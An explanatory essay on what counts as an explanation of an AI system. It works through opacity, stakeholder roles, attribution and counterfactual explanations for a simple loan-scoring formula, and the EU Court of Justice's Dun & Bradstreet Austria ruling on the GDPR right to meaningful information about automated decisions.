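# What counts as an explanation of an AI system, and whether every system needs one

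## What is being asked when an AI system must be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it works in general. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning. Programmers decide every rule in a conventional program. In machine learning, developers choose the program's general form, a learning procedure and a set of examples, and the procedure then sets the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. There may be billions of these, and the developers often cannot say what any one of them contributes. Customers, regulators and lawmakers still demand explanations of such systems, though they do not all mean the same thing by "explanation".

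*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes what different people need to know about a machine learning system that a bank uses to score loan applications. The system has correlated the income, age and address of past borrowers with whether they repaid, and it gives each new applicant a number for the risk of lending. The clerk at the counter has to know whether to enter a date of birth as YYYYMMDD or DDMMYYYY, because the wrong order makes the score meaningless. The back-office employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score such as 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A refused applicant wants to know which factors counted against her. An engineer who has to change the model's behaviour needs to know which variables inside it carry the input through to the score, and a regulator needs to find out whether the model has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of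 risk. An explanation that suits one of these people may not help another, since the regulator has no use for the clerk's and the applicant probably wouldn't understand the engineer's.

Zednik takes this list from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), who sorted the people around a machine-learning system into six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?*

| Role | Who fills it at the bank | What they would want to know |
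|---|---|---|
| Creators | The bank's developers, or an outside firm | How the model gets from input to score, so as to improve it |
| Operators | Counter staff | What to enter, and which output to pass on |
| Executors | Senior staff who settle the lending decision | What the score means for that decision |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the bank refused, and how to contest the refusal or do better next time |
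| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | What data about them the system holds, and what deleting it would change |
| Examiners | Financial regulators, ombudsman staff | Whether the system obeys the law, and how it reached past outputs |

The roles overlap. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a model recommends a treatment. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. An applicant who knows exactly how the score works can try to lower it, which she may regard as self-improvement and the lender as gaming the system. An examiner who investigates a year later needs the explanation that held on the day of the decision, which may no longer be recoverable from a model that keeps updating itself.

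*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes of this kind as too coarse and too static. These schemes also confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor with little machine-learning expertise, for example, may still want the fine detail that the role lists reserve for developers. The criticism seems fair, and Zednik concedes that two people in the same role may need different explanations. Someone's role helps in guessing what she wants explained, but the guess may be wrong.

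### Opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines opacity, which people attribute to a system when they call it a black box, as a relation between a process and a person. A process is opaque to a person at a given time exactly when at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is unknown to that person at that time. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, and philosophers of AI later adopted the definition.

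So the loan model can be opaque to the applicant but clear to an engineer, who may herself have found it opaque a few months earlier. The definition is also strict, because not knowing a single element is enough to make the system opaque to someone. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers could construct "partial" and "full" versions for themselves. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) treats opacity as a matter of degree: a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On Vaassen's account, a factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor while leaving the other causes alone goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. If better references would have got a candidate the job, her poor references explain the rejection, however the system encodes them.

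Whether a system is opaque to someone depends on what counts as an epistemically relevant element, which Humphreys leaves loose. He writes that it depends on the kind of process, and apparently on the person too: one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step in order to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Zednik suggests that an element might be a step between input and output, and that it is relevant to someone who knows it and can cite it to explain the output. This cannot be literally true, because nobody could then lack knowledge of a relevant element and nothing would ever be opaque. The workable reading is that an element is relevant to a person if she could cite it to explain the output once she knew it. An engineer might cite a parameter value, and the applicant might cite her income.

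Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given her nature, could never know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are too fast and too complex to follow. Zednik takes "could never" in a practical sense, relative to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce the number of processes that count as essentially opaque.

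Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three reasons why a person may lack this knowledge. A company or state may keep its method secret on purpose, the person may lack the technical skill to read the material, or the scale and form of the learned model may make it opaque even to trained readers. The remedy depends on the reason. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or translation can make up for missing skill, but a highly trained engineer with full access still faces billions of interacting numbers. The refused applicant may well face all three obstacles. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and identifies her third form as a variant of Humphreys's. The two accounts are compatible, since Humphreys defines opacity and Burrell classifies its causes.

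Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a similar list but replaces the reader's lack of skill, which is on Burrell's list, with the complexity of the whole product. His example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The company published a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks, but withheld the training data and the number of parameters. Even with that information, any given effect of the system might come from the training data, one of several rounds of training, or the filters and other software around the model, and no single inquirer could keep track of it all.

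### Explanation, transparency and justification

Tomsett and colleagues define an explanation as information that a system provides about the cause of an output, and an interpretation as what a person makes of that information. Lazar defines explaining as giving an audience information that enables it to reach a justified understanding, so a mere feeling of having understood does not count. The information needed depends on the audience's aims and abilities. For example, someone who wants to build the same Lego castle as you needs to hear how you did it, step by step. A page of coefficients that the bank posts to the applicant is an explanation by Tomsett's definition but very likely not by Lazar's.

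"Transparency" also has two meanings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines it as the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they realise they are doing so. By that definition, a bank that puts its model's weights online has gone a long way towards transparency. Zednik and Vaassen treat transparency as the opposite of opacity, so for them the weights make the model transparent only to someone who can get an explanation out of them. This second meaning is the one that matters to the applicant, and publishing the weights does not guarantee that the model is transparent to her.

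Related terms are also used inconsistently. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why, whereas Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the last two as the same thing. When a law or a company promises one of them, it is hard to tell from the term alone what a person will get.

Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. If the model lowered the applicant's score because she was born abroad, saying so explains the refusal but does not justify it. If the bank instead points to two unpaid debts that the model never took into account, those debts may be a good reason to refuse her, but they played no part in the refusal.

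Not everyone separates explanation from justification in this way. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) found that some AI researchers use the two words as synonyms, while others distinguish them. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), on reason-giving in law, treats explanation as part of justification, in which a decision-maker identifies the main factors and then says why the result is right and just. Lazar counts an agent's justifying reasons among the things an explanation may cite. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), goes further. Its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* gives justifying the result to the person affected as the *primary* aim of explaining it. An organisation with that aim has a motive to prefer reasons that sound good over the reasons that produced the result, although the same guidance also asks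 it to make the actual reasoning clear.

The ICO also distinguishes explanations by what they explain. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind one decision in plain language. A process-based explanation describes how the organisation designs and runs the system. Several of the questions about the loan fall between the two, because they concern how the model behaves across all applicants. The regulator can seldom detect a bias against foreign-born applicants from a single refusal. Vaassen points out that people also ask before a decision is made, as when someone who has not yet applied wants to know which factors would count if she did.

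### What people offer as an explanation

Seven kinds of information regularly go under the name:

- **Code and weights:** the program text and the numbers that training produced.
- **Feature attributions:** scores for how much each input contributed, such as a heatmap over the pixels of an image.
- **Counterfactuals:** what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change.
- **Simplified stand-in models:** a small, readable model that roughly reproduces the outputs of the large one.
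- **The system's own account:** the reasons that a language model writes out for its answer.
- **Internal mechanisms:** parts of the network and what they do, for instance a unit that responds to one kind of object.
- **Records of training and performance:** where the data came from, how the developers tested the system, how often it errs.

Some of these, like the code, already exist when the system goes into use. Others come from a separate method applied afterwards and are usually approximations, so they may not faithfully describe what the system did.

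The ICO's list is wider still. Alongside the rationale for a decision it includes information about data, fairness, safety and performance, impact, and responsibility, so that the contact details of the team that handles human reviews become part of an explanation. Tomsett's definition would leave them out, because they have no bearing on what caused the output. (The guidance may change. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the full document, has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025.)

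How much detail a person needs is a separate question from what kind they need. Vaassen notes that hiring committees give reasons like unconvincing references or a lack of relevant experience, and nobody expects a report on the members' neurons. The ICO appears to take a similar view of explanations for the general public. Its 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions warns organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. This advice is about avoiding confusion and doesn't settle what an engineer or a court should receive.

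### Stakes, and the two disputes

The six roles fit a route planner and a military targeting system equally well, and Tomsett and colleagues apply them to both. The two systems differ in their stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong or unfair output can do. Stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people it affects. A bad route delays a driver by a few minutes, while a mistaken identification can kill someone, which no one can reverse. The refused loan falls somewhere between, since another bank may lend the money, though the house may be sold to someone else first. Stakes are separate from how often a system errs, so a very accurate system can still have very high stakes.

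A system may have low stakes in each decision but high stakes overall. Lazar observes that a platform's choice to promote or demote one person's post may matter little, while its choices over everyone's posts can shape public debate. Vaassen cites Cathy O'Neil's popular account of harmful algorithms, which lists scale as a separate feature, alongside opacity and damage.

Arguments about explaining AI involve two disputes, and people easily slip from one to the other. The first is over what counts as an explanation. A bank that has refused an applicant could give her the model's weights, a table estimating how much each input affected the decision, the income at which it would have accepted her, or a record showing that the model errs less often than the bank's staff. People disagree about which of these would answer her, and about whether an approximate account of what the model did is good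 enough.

The other dispute is over whether every system needs an explanation. When NIST circulated draft principles for explainable AI in 2020, the law firm Wiley objected in *Can AI Explain Itself?* that they seemed to cover all AI decisions, even low-risk ones, which might be neither feasible nor optimal for many systems. Some would require explanations only for decisions that can do harm. But Tomsett and colleagues accept that a person may want an explanation out of curiosity, and Lazar's example makes it hard to call a system harmless on the basis of one output. An intermediate position is that the duty to explain grows with the stakes. NIST's framework comes close to this view on transparency, advising developers to consider adjusting their practices proportionately when life or liberty is at risk.

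## A loan-scoring model: is explaining the same as removing opacity?

Zednik comes close to saying that explaining a system is the same as removing its opacity. He argues that people cannot perform their roles around a machine learning system while it is opaque to them, and that the way to make it transparent is to find explanations. On this view, explaining the bank's loan model to someone means giving her the epistemically relevant elements she lacks. The view is attractive because it turns a vague demand into a search for particular missing facts. A good way to test it is to take a model about which no facts are missing and see whether anything remains to explain.

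### What, why, how and where

Zednik deliberately leaves the word "explain" ambiguous. The elements that explain a system may be physical structures, mathematical states or even reasons, much as one can explain a person's behaviour by her neurons, the computations in her brain or her beliefs and desires. He considers all of these kinds of explanation equally legitimate. To work out which kind suits which people, he borrows from David Marr, whose 1982 book on vision set out how to explain any system that processes information.

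Marr separated three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware the work happens. Zednik matches these questions to the roles at the bank.

| Question | Level | What would answer it | Who mostly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Computational | The risk value for each combination of income, date of birth and address | Operators |
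| Why does it do that? | Computational | The pattern among real borrowers that those values follow | Executors, examiners, applicants, past borrowers |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The steps and learned categories between input and score | Creators |
| Where does it do it? | Implementational | The hardware that stores and processes the data | Creators, now and then others |

"Why" has an unusual sense here. Suppose *f* is the model's mapping from inputs to outputs, and *f′* is the regularity in the world that connects people's actual incomes and addresses with whether they repay. A what-question is about *f* alone, while a why-question is about which regularity in the world *f* corresponds to and whether it is the one the bank wanted. Zednik illustrates this with a famous and probably apocryphal story about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly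 tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks stood under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It sorted those photographs correctly, so checking only its outputs on them would not have revealed the problem.

Making the model transparent to the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator therefore means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and now operates. Its creators have to look inside because they want to change its behaviour, but even they gain little from individual parameter values. Zednik supposes that the loan model has formed categories that roughly match character traits such as "honest" or "foolhardy". The model might then classify an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, while a bank employee would consider him harmless. To prevent this, an engineer needs to find the category and learn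 how it affects the score. Where-questions come up less often, but a past borrower may want to know which country's law covers the server that holds her data.

Zednik defends the focus on why-questions for applicants partly by arguing that applicants own their personal data while the provider owns the procedures. This argument is weak because people may need to know how a procedure that judges them works, even if a company owns it. A stronger argument is that most applicants could do nothing with a list of learned categories, although that will vary among applicants.

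### A model with nothing hidden

Suppose the bank scraps its neural network and scores people with a formula, which it publishes in full:

*score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) − 40 × debt-to-income ratio + 2 × years at current address*

The bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.45 and moved house a year ago. Her score is 15 − 18 + 2 = −1, so the bank refuses her. She faces none of the three obstacles that Burrell listed, because the bank keeps nothing secret, she can do the arithmetic, and the model has only three weights.

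A reader can answer more of Marr's questions from the formula than from a neural network's code. The formula is both the mapping from inputs to scores and the procedure for computing them, so it shows what the model does and how, but not why. It does not show whether people who stay longer at one address really repay more often, or whether years at an address stands in for something else, such as having grown up in the country. A regulator looking for discrimination against immigrants would find no variable for birthplace and might wrongly stop there. She would have to compare the scores with facts about the borrowers, as Zednik recommends. The published formula is therefore not yet a counterexample to his view, because it leaves open a question he considers important.

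Suppose the bank also publishes its anonymised repayment records, and they show that all three factors predict repayment about as strongly as the weights imply. The applicant now has everything the framework lists, except perhaps the location of the server. But when she asks why the bank refused her, it is still unclear what the bank should cite.

### Choosing a comparison

One natural answer is whichever factor hurt her most. The usual way to find it is to compare her with someone else and multiply each weight by the difference between the two of them. The result depends on who the other person is:

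| Comparison applicant (income, ratio, years) | Their score | Income | Debt ratio | Address | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000, 0.30, 5 | 18 | −5 | −6 | −8 | Address |
| €45,000, 0.35, 2 | 12.5 | −7.5 | −4 | −2 | Income |
| €36,000, 0.25, 3 | 14 | −3 | −8 | −4 | Debt ratio |
| €34,000, 0.40, 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | None |

Every row is correct, and its three contributions add up exactly to the gap between the two scores. But any of the three factors can contribute the most, depending on which applicant is used for comparison, and all three contribute equally in the comparison with the last applicant, who only just passes. The formula provides no basis for preferring one comparison to another.

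People who use attribution software may not notice that they have chosen a comparison. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, points out that the popular tools LIME and SHAP often implicitly compare against the model's average output, although other comparisons may matter more to the person asking. The choice can also be abused. A bank criticised for penalising people who move house could pick the second row and truthfully report that the applicant's address counted least against her.

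Instead of giving attributions, the bank could tell her what would have got her approved. She is six points short. An income of €42,000, a ratio of 0.30 or four years at her address would each close the gap if the other two inputs stayed the same. So would countless combinations of smaller changes, including the one in the last row of the table. The bank cannot choose among these just by looking for the smallest change, because euros, ratios and years have no common unit. In percentage terms, the ratio has to change least, by a third, compared with 40 per cent for income and 300 per cent for years. But if the smallest change is the one that takes the least effort, it is staying at her address for three more years.

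This difficulty is general. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez finds no principled way to decide how to measure closeness in a given case. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show that different sets of axioms lead to five fundamentally different types of counterfactual explanation, some about a single decision and others about the model as a whole.

The figure of €42,000 also wrongly assumes that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio stays the same when her income rises. A ratio of 0.45 on €30,000 means she has debts of €13,500. If her salary rises while her debts stay the same, the ratio falls, and she reaches the threshold at €36,000, where the sum is 18 − 15 + 2 = 5. The higher figure is right only if she borrows enough as she earns more to keep the ratio at 0.45. An applicant who believed it would wait for a pay rise of €12,000 when she needs one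 of €6,000.

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds* describes the fault well when it calls many counterfactual explanations under-specified rather than false. Finding an input that flips the output answers a question about the model, but anyone who offers that input as an explanation or as advice must also consider what could really have been different, and for whom. Páez likewise complains that many methods treat the inputs as causally independent when they are not. Here the missing link is that a raise changes two inputs at once. That is a fact about the applicant's finances, not the scoring procedure, which again favours looking outside the model rather than inside it.

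### A rule that covers other cases

Buijsman would say that the trouble comes from offering single cases without a rule. He takes his definition from the philosopher of science James Woodward, on whose account to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Applied to an algorithm *b* that turned input *X₁* into a certain output, an explanation needs a generalisation *G* that meets two conditions:

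- *G* gives the right output for *X₁*, within a chosen margin of error.
- *G* also gives the right output, within that margin, for at least one other input *X₂* for which *b*'s output is different.

His everyday example is a window broken by a baseball. "A slower ball would not have broken it" is informative because the listener fills in a rule about speed and glass. "It would not have broken if the Earth had had a different mass" may be just as true, since a heavier Earth would have pulled the ball to the ground first, but it explains almost nothing to a listener who doesn't know the physics.

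The refused applicant would also fill in a rule, probably the wrong one. If she hears only that €42,000 would have been enough, she may conclude that the bank lends to people who earn €42,000. Yet someone on that income with a ratio of 0.5 and one year at his address scores 3 and is refused, while someone on €30,000 with a ratio of 0.30 and the same single year gets the loan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) likewise argues that applicants who try to act on a counterfactual rely on assumptions about how the algorithm behaves, and that for complex models their intuitive reading may be invalid. With this formula, a higher income at least never lowers the score, but with a neural network it might.

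The published formula is an explanation under Buijsman's definition, and it is exact. A helpful bank employee could also put it in a form that suits the applicant by telling her that she was six points short, and that she would gain a point for every extra €2,000 of income, every 0.025 reduction in the ratio or every additional six months at her address. That gives her every comparison in the table at once.

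A neural network's complete function also meets the definition, because it reproduces every output, but Buijsman denies that it explains well. He ranks explanations by depth, and a deeper one answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It uses more abstract variables, covers a broader range of cases and makes fewer errors. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. But an explanation can be too abstract. "Because the card was stimulating" is worse, even though it covers more cases, including food and a tickle on the chin. He therefore adds that variables should be specific, which rules out those that include factors irrelevant to the case.

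The loan formula is a problem for these criteria. The answer "because your score was below 5" is more abstract than her three numbers, since they imply it but it does not imply them. It is also never wrong. The specificity test does not seem to rule it out in favour of her income either, because an income of €30,000 would then have to lead to refusal whatever her debts and address, and it does not. So the criteria appear to favour an answer that is true of every refused customer and useless to them. Buijsman could reply that people want to know how the *inputs* determine the output, and a score is not an input. But he accepts other variables computed from inputs, such as whether a picture is mostly yellow, so he would need to say why the score is different.

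Buijsman's criterion of breadth works better, and it leads back to Zednik. Some image classifiers recognise a tench, a fish, by detecting human fingers, because anglers hold up their catch in the training photographs. The deeper explanation is that the network could easily be accurate by using a strong but irrelevant correlation in the data. Buijsman notes that the same explanation covers a recruitment system that rejects women for engineering jobs. For the loan, the deeper explanation would be about the past borrowers from whom the bank derived its weights, and no one can read that explanation off the formula.

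The evidence that people do better with rules is mixed. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a system that advised on insulin doses, people who saw counterfactual examples did no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule became better at naming the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting new advice. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to only one decision. That would fit Buijsman's theory, and he also cites work by Lim and colleagues in which decision rules led to the most accurate predictions. However, a test of whether people can name the decisive factor relies on there being only one, and the refused applicant had three.

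Buijsman deliberately leaves the listener's background knowledge out of his account. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) include it in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*. Their definition is also inspired by counterfactual explanations, but they argue that an explainer must consider how far the listener already believes each fact that could be cited. This would help the bank choose which facts to give a loan applicant. If she knows that she earns little and owes a lot, but doesn't suspect that moving house could count against her, the bank should tell her about the address. If she thinks she has paid off most of her debts, it should tell her that it has recorded her ratio as 0.45. The definition is less helpful for an applicant who has already read everything, since she would already know any fact the bank could cite. Perhaps that is the right result,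 and she no longer needs an explanation from the bank.

### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez considers the search for a definition of explanation in AI hopeless and would rather drop the word. He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), who argued that no amount of complexity makes something unexplainable, and that four established models of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. In the oldest of these models, Carl Hempel's, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances, all of which must be true. For a neural network, the weights would serve as the laws and the input as the circumstances.

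Páez objects that in a nonlinear system the effect of one input depends on the values of all the others, so nobody can say what the weights mean in terms of the original inputs. He also objects that a trained model is custom-made for a single purpose and lacks the generality of a law. His third objection is that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using, because many different settings would predict equally well. This looks mistaken, because an engineer can read off the values that training ended with, even though it could have ended with others. Zednik observes that developers typically have access to these values.

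The loan formula is linear, so the worry about nonlinearity doesn't apply. Each input has a fixed effect, and the refusal follows from the formula and three numbers in one line of arithmetic. If Hempel's model of explanation fits any AI system, it fits this one. But all three inputs have equal standing in the deduction, so it doesn't help us decide which to mention.

Páez wants to replace explanation with understanding, which he thinks people show by using a system successfully. Someone understands a system to the extent that she can work out what it would do in other cases, repair it, profit from it or game it. One advantage of this view is that understanding can be tested. The bank could describe ten invented customers to the applicant and ask her which of them it would approve. Publishing the formula is not enough to pass that test, because some people who receive it will still give wrong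 answers. It is also not necessary, since someone who had tried enough cases on the bank's website might get all ten right without seeing the formula.

For large models, Páez recommends simplified stand-ins, or surrogates, such as short decision trees. These are false in detail, but he thinks they only need to be "true enough" for the user's purpose. Will Fleisher defends idealised explanations on related grounds. For a formula with three inputs, a surrogate adds nothing.

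The test of successful use could mislead in other cases. The bank might return to a neural network that also uses postcodes, and give its customers a checklist about income and debt that predicts 95 per cent of the network's decisions. An applicant could plan very well with the checklist and never find out that her neighbourhood counted against her. She would pass the test without knowing why the bank refused her. Páez can answer that success depends on what she is trying to do, and that the checklist is inadequate if she wants to challenge the decision. That is a good answer, but it means somebody has to decide which of her aims the bank must serve.

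Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, focuses on one of those aims, contestability, which she defines as giving a person enough information to use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. She distinguishes this from justification and from recourse, which concerns how to get a better result next time. Suppose the bank mistakenly recorded the applicant's ratio as 0.45 when the true figure is 0.30. Telling her that €42,000 would have been enough doesn't reveal the error. Showing her the formula and the recorded inputs reveals it at once, because with the correct ratio she scores exactly 5. Huang proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on a model. Anyone with the published formula can test as many as they like, which is a strong practical argument for publishing it.

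### Reasons that justify

The applicant may accept every number and still ask why moving house for work should count against her. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, thinks people worry about opacity because of this kind of complaint. When a system rejects someone's credit card application and she asks why, she wants reasons that justify the rejection, not just its causes. Müller prefers Durán and Formanek's (2018) definition, on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of the *justification*. By that definition, the formula can be opaque even if the calculation is perfectly clear.

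The published material answers part of her question. The repayment records show that time at an address predicts repayment, but they do not show that the bank may hold a recent move against someone who moved for a job, or that it could not have used a factor that disadvantages newcomers less. If she is asking for a justification, even knowing everything about the model would not be enough, because she is asking what lenders ought to do.

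The applicant still needs to know which factors led to the refusal before she can ask whether they were good reasons for it. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which would justify the act whether or not it moved anyone. They want explanations to provide motivating reasons, and they argue that methods applied to a model after the fact provide normative ones at most. Müller's emphasis on justification, like the ICO's, carries the risk that the bank will offer reasons that played no part in the refusal. The formula has no motives, but the people who chose to count years at an address do, and Müller says that the aim for now is to enable the humans who use an AI system to explain *their* decisions.

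Müller also sorts opacity into three levels:

- **Shallow opacity:** the people affected do not know how the system reached its output, but the institution knows or could find out.
- **Standard opacity:** the experts do not know either, as with most neural networks.
- **Deep opacity:** even the experts could not possibly know, whatever efforts they made.

Publishing the formula removes shallow opacity, and the model never had standard opacity. Deep opacity concerns what a body of data could reveal. Nobody can say in advance what future methods will extract from a dataset, or what someone will learn by combining it with another, and researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in data that had seemed safe to release. To answer the applicant's question, the imaginary bank has just published its anonymised repayment records. She can understand why she was refused, but the bank can no longer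 tell its past borrowers what those records could reveal about them. Making a model transparent to one person can therefore leave others facing a new kind of opacity.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

If removing opacity means supplying every relevant element, as Humphreys's strict definition suggests, then an explanation does not require it. An employee can give the applicant a true and useful answer by telling her that a ratio of 0.30 would have been enough and that every 0.025 is worth a point, even if she still knows nothing about how the bank weighs income. But an answer must tell her something she didn't already know to explain anything to her, so Zednik is right in a weaker sense that explaining reduces opacity.

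Removing opacity is not sufficient for explanation either. With the formula, the threshold, her own record and the repayment data, the applicant can construct every explanation discussed above, but she still has to choose among them and has no justification for the weight the model gives her address.

Zednik could reply that her question, "Why did you refuse me?", was incomplete because it left out a comparison. "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague?" picks out one row of the table, from which the answer can be calculated. Buijsman would agree, since he thinks all explanations answer contrastive questions of this sort. The reply succeeds for attributions. It helps less with counterfactuals, because even "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" can be answered with a pay rise, a smaller debt, a longer stay or any combination of these.

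He could also point out that he counts reasons among the possible elements. If the applicant lacks the bank's justification, then she lacks a relevant element, and the bank was wrong to think that it had removed all the opacity. This reply protects the theory, but if the relevant elements include whatever would answer the person's question, then explaining removes opacity by definition, and the theory doesn't help the bank decide what to write in the letter.

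Marr's four questions keep the framework from being empty in this way. A regulator who uses them will correctly check the repayment records even when the formula seems unobjectionable. But Marr's "why" is about how well a model fits its environment, while the applicant wants to know why the bank turned *her* down and whether it was entitled to. Which of those questions the bank must answer depends on what she wants to do and what the law entitles her to. The EU's Court of Justice considered that legal entitlement in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

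## A refused phone contract: what a court accepts as an explanation

A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had run an automated check and rated her a bad risk. To find out why, CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Her dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled on what those words require.

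The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". She still could not tell which facts had counted against her, because the company had not explained how it turned details such as an address or a date of birth into numbers. The information also seemed to be wrong. It showed her as having very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal found that she was not creditworthy enough for a contract of €10 a month.

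Austria's data-protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the law by giving her neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city declined, saying the company had already done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. She sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should hand over.

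The expert wanted CK to have her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to give her the results of other people scored by the same rule. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in his opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reports that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation. An Advocate General advises the Court before it rules, and the judges need not follow the advice. Disclosing these cases would have exposed other people's finances to CK, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU how far the right went.

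### A formula is not enough

The judges ruled that CK is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The judges derived this standard from the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people exercise their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to express their view of an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

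Merely sending her a complex mathematical formula would not meet the standard, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A company that gave CK its entire algorithm could therefore still owe her an explanation. Richard de la Tour had gone a little further. He thought companies need not disclose their algorithms to the people they score, because most of those people would find an algorithm too technical to understand.

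A formula can still be useful under the ruling, since the judges objected only to complex ones sent with nothing else. The imaginary bank's three-weight formula is hardly complex, and a letter that included it with the applicant's own figures and a sentence on how to read them might well satisfy a court.

The Austrian court must decide what explanation is sufficient in CK's case, but the CJEU suggested that it could accept one telling her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although "the extent to which" suits a rule such as "every six months at your address adds a point" at least as well. The judges did not indicate which changes the company should mention, so the problem of choosing among counterfactuals remains. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the company might have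 used. If CK learned that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she could do nothing to get a better score next time, but she might have a good complaint about age discrimination. A company that wanted to avoid such complaints could tell her about her address instead.

The words "actually applied" are probably the most demanding part of the ruling. They rule out reasons that sound good but played no part in the refusal. The judges also held that complex processing does not release a company from its duty to explain. A company whose own engineers cannot trace how a neural network arrives at its scores would therefore seem to have to switch to a simpler model or rely on an approximate account of the network. The judges did not have to decide in CK's case whether an approximation would be good enough.

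### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's defence had some legal basis. Richard de la Tour says that Austria's supreme court and most of the country's legal scholars regarded scoring algorithms as trade secrets. Under the GDPR, access to one's data should not adversely affect other people's rights, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights should not lead to a refusal to give any information at all.

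The CJEU requires a company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, to give it to the data-protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides, case by case, and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied people access where it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

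The arrangement works well against a company that claims secrecy for everything, but less well for the person who asked. The Vienna court had already pointed out that if only a judge sees the details, that person may be unable to check whether what the company tells them is correct. The legal comment *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as a first step because consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data, only a right to have an authority decide whether they may. The process is also slow. By the time the CJEU ruled, CK had held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years.

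### Who may ask

The right to an explanation covers only some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions described in Article 22, and Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks that article down into three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

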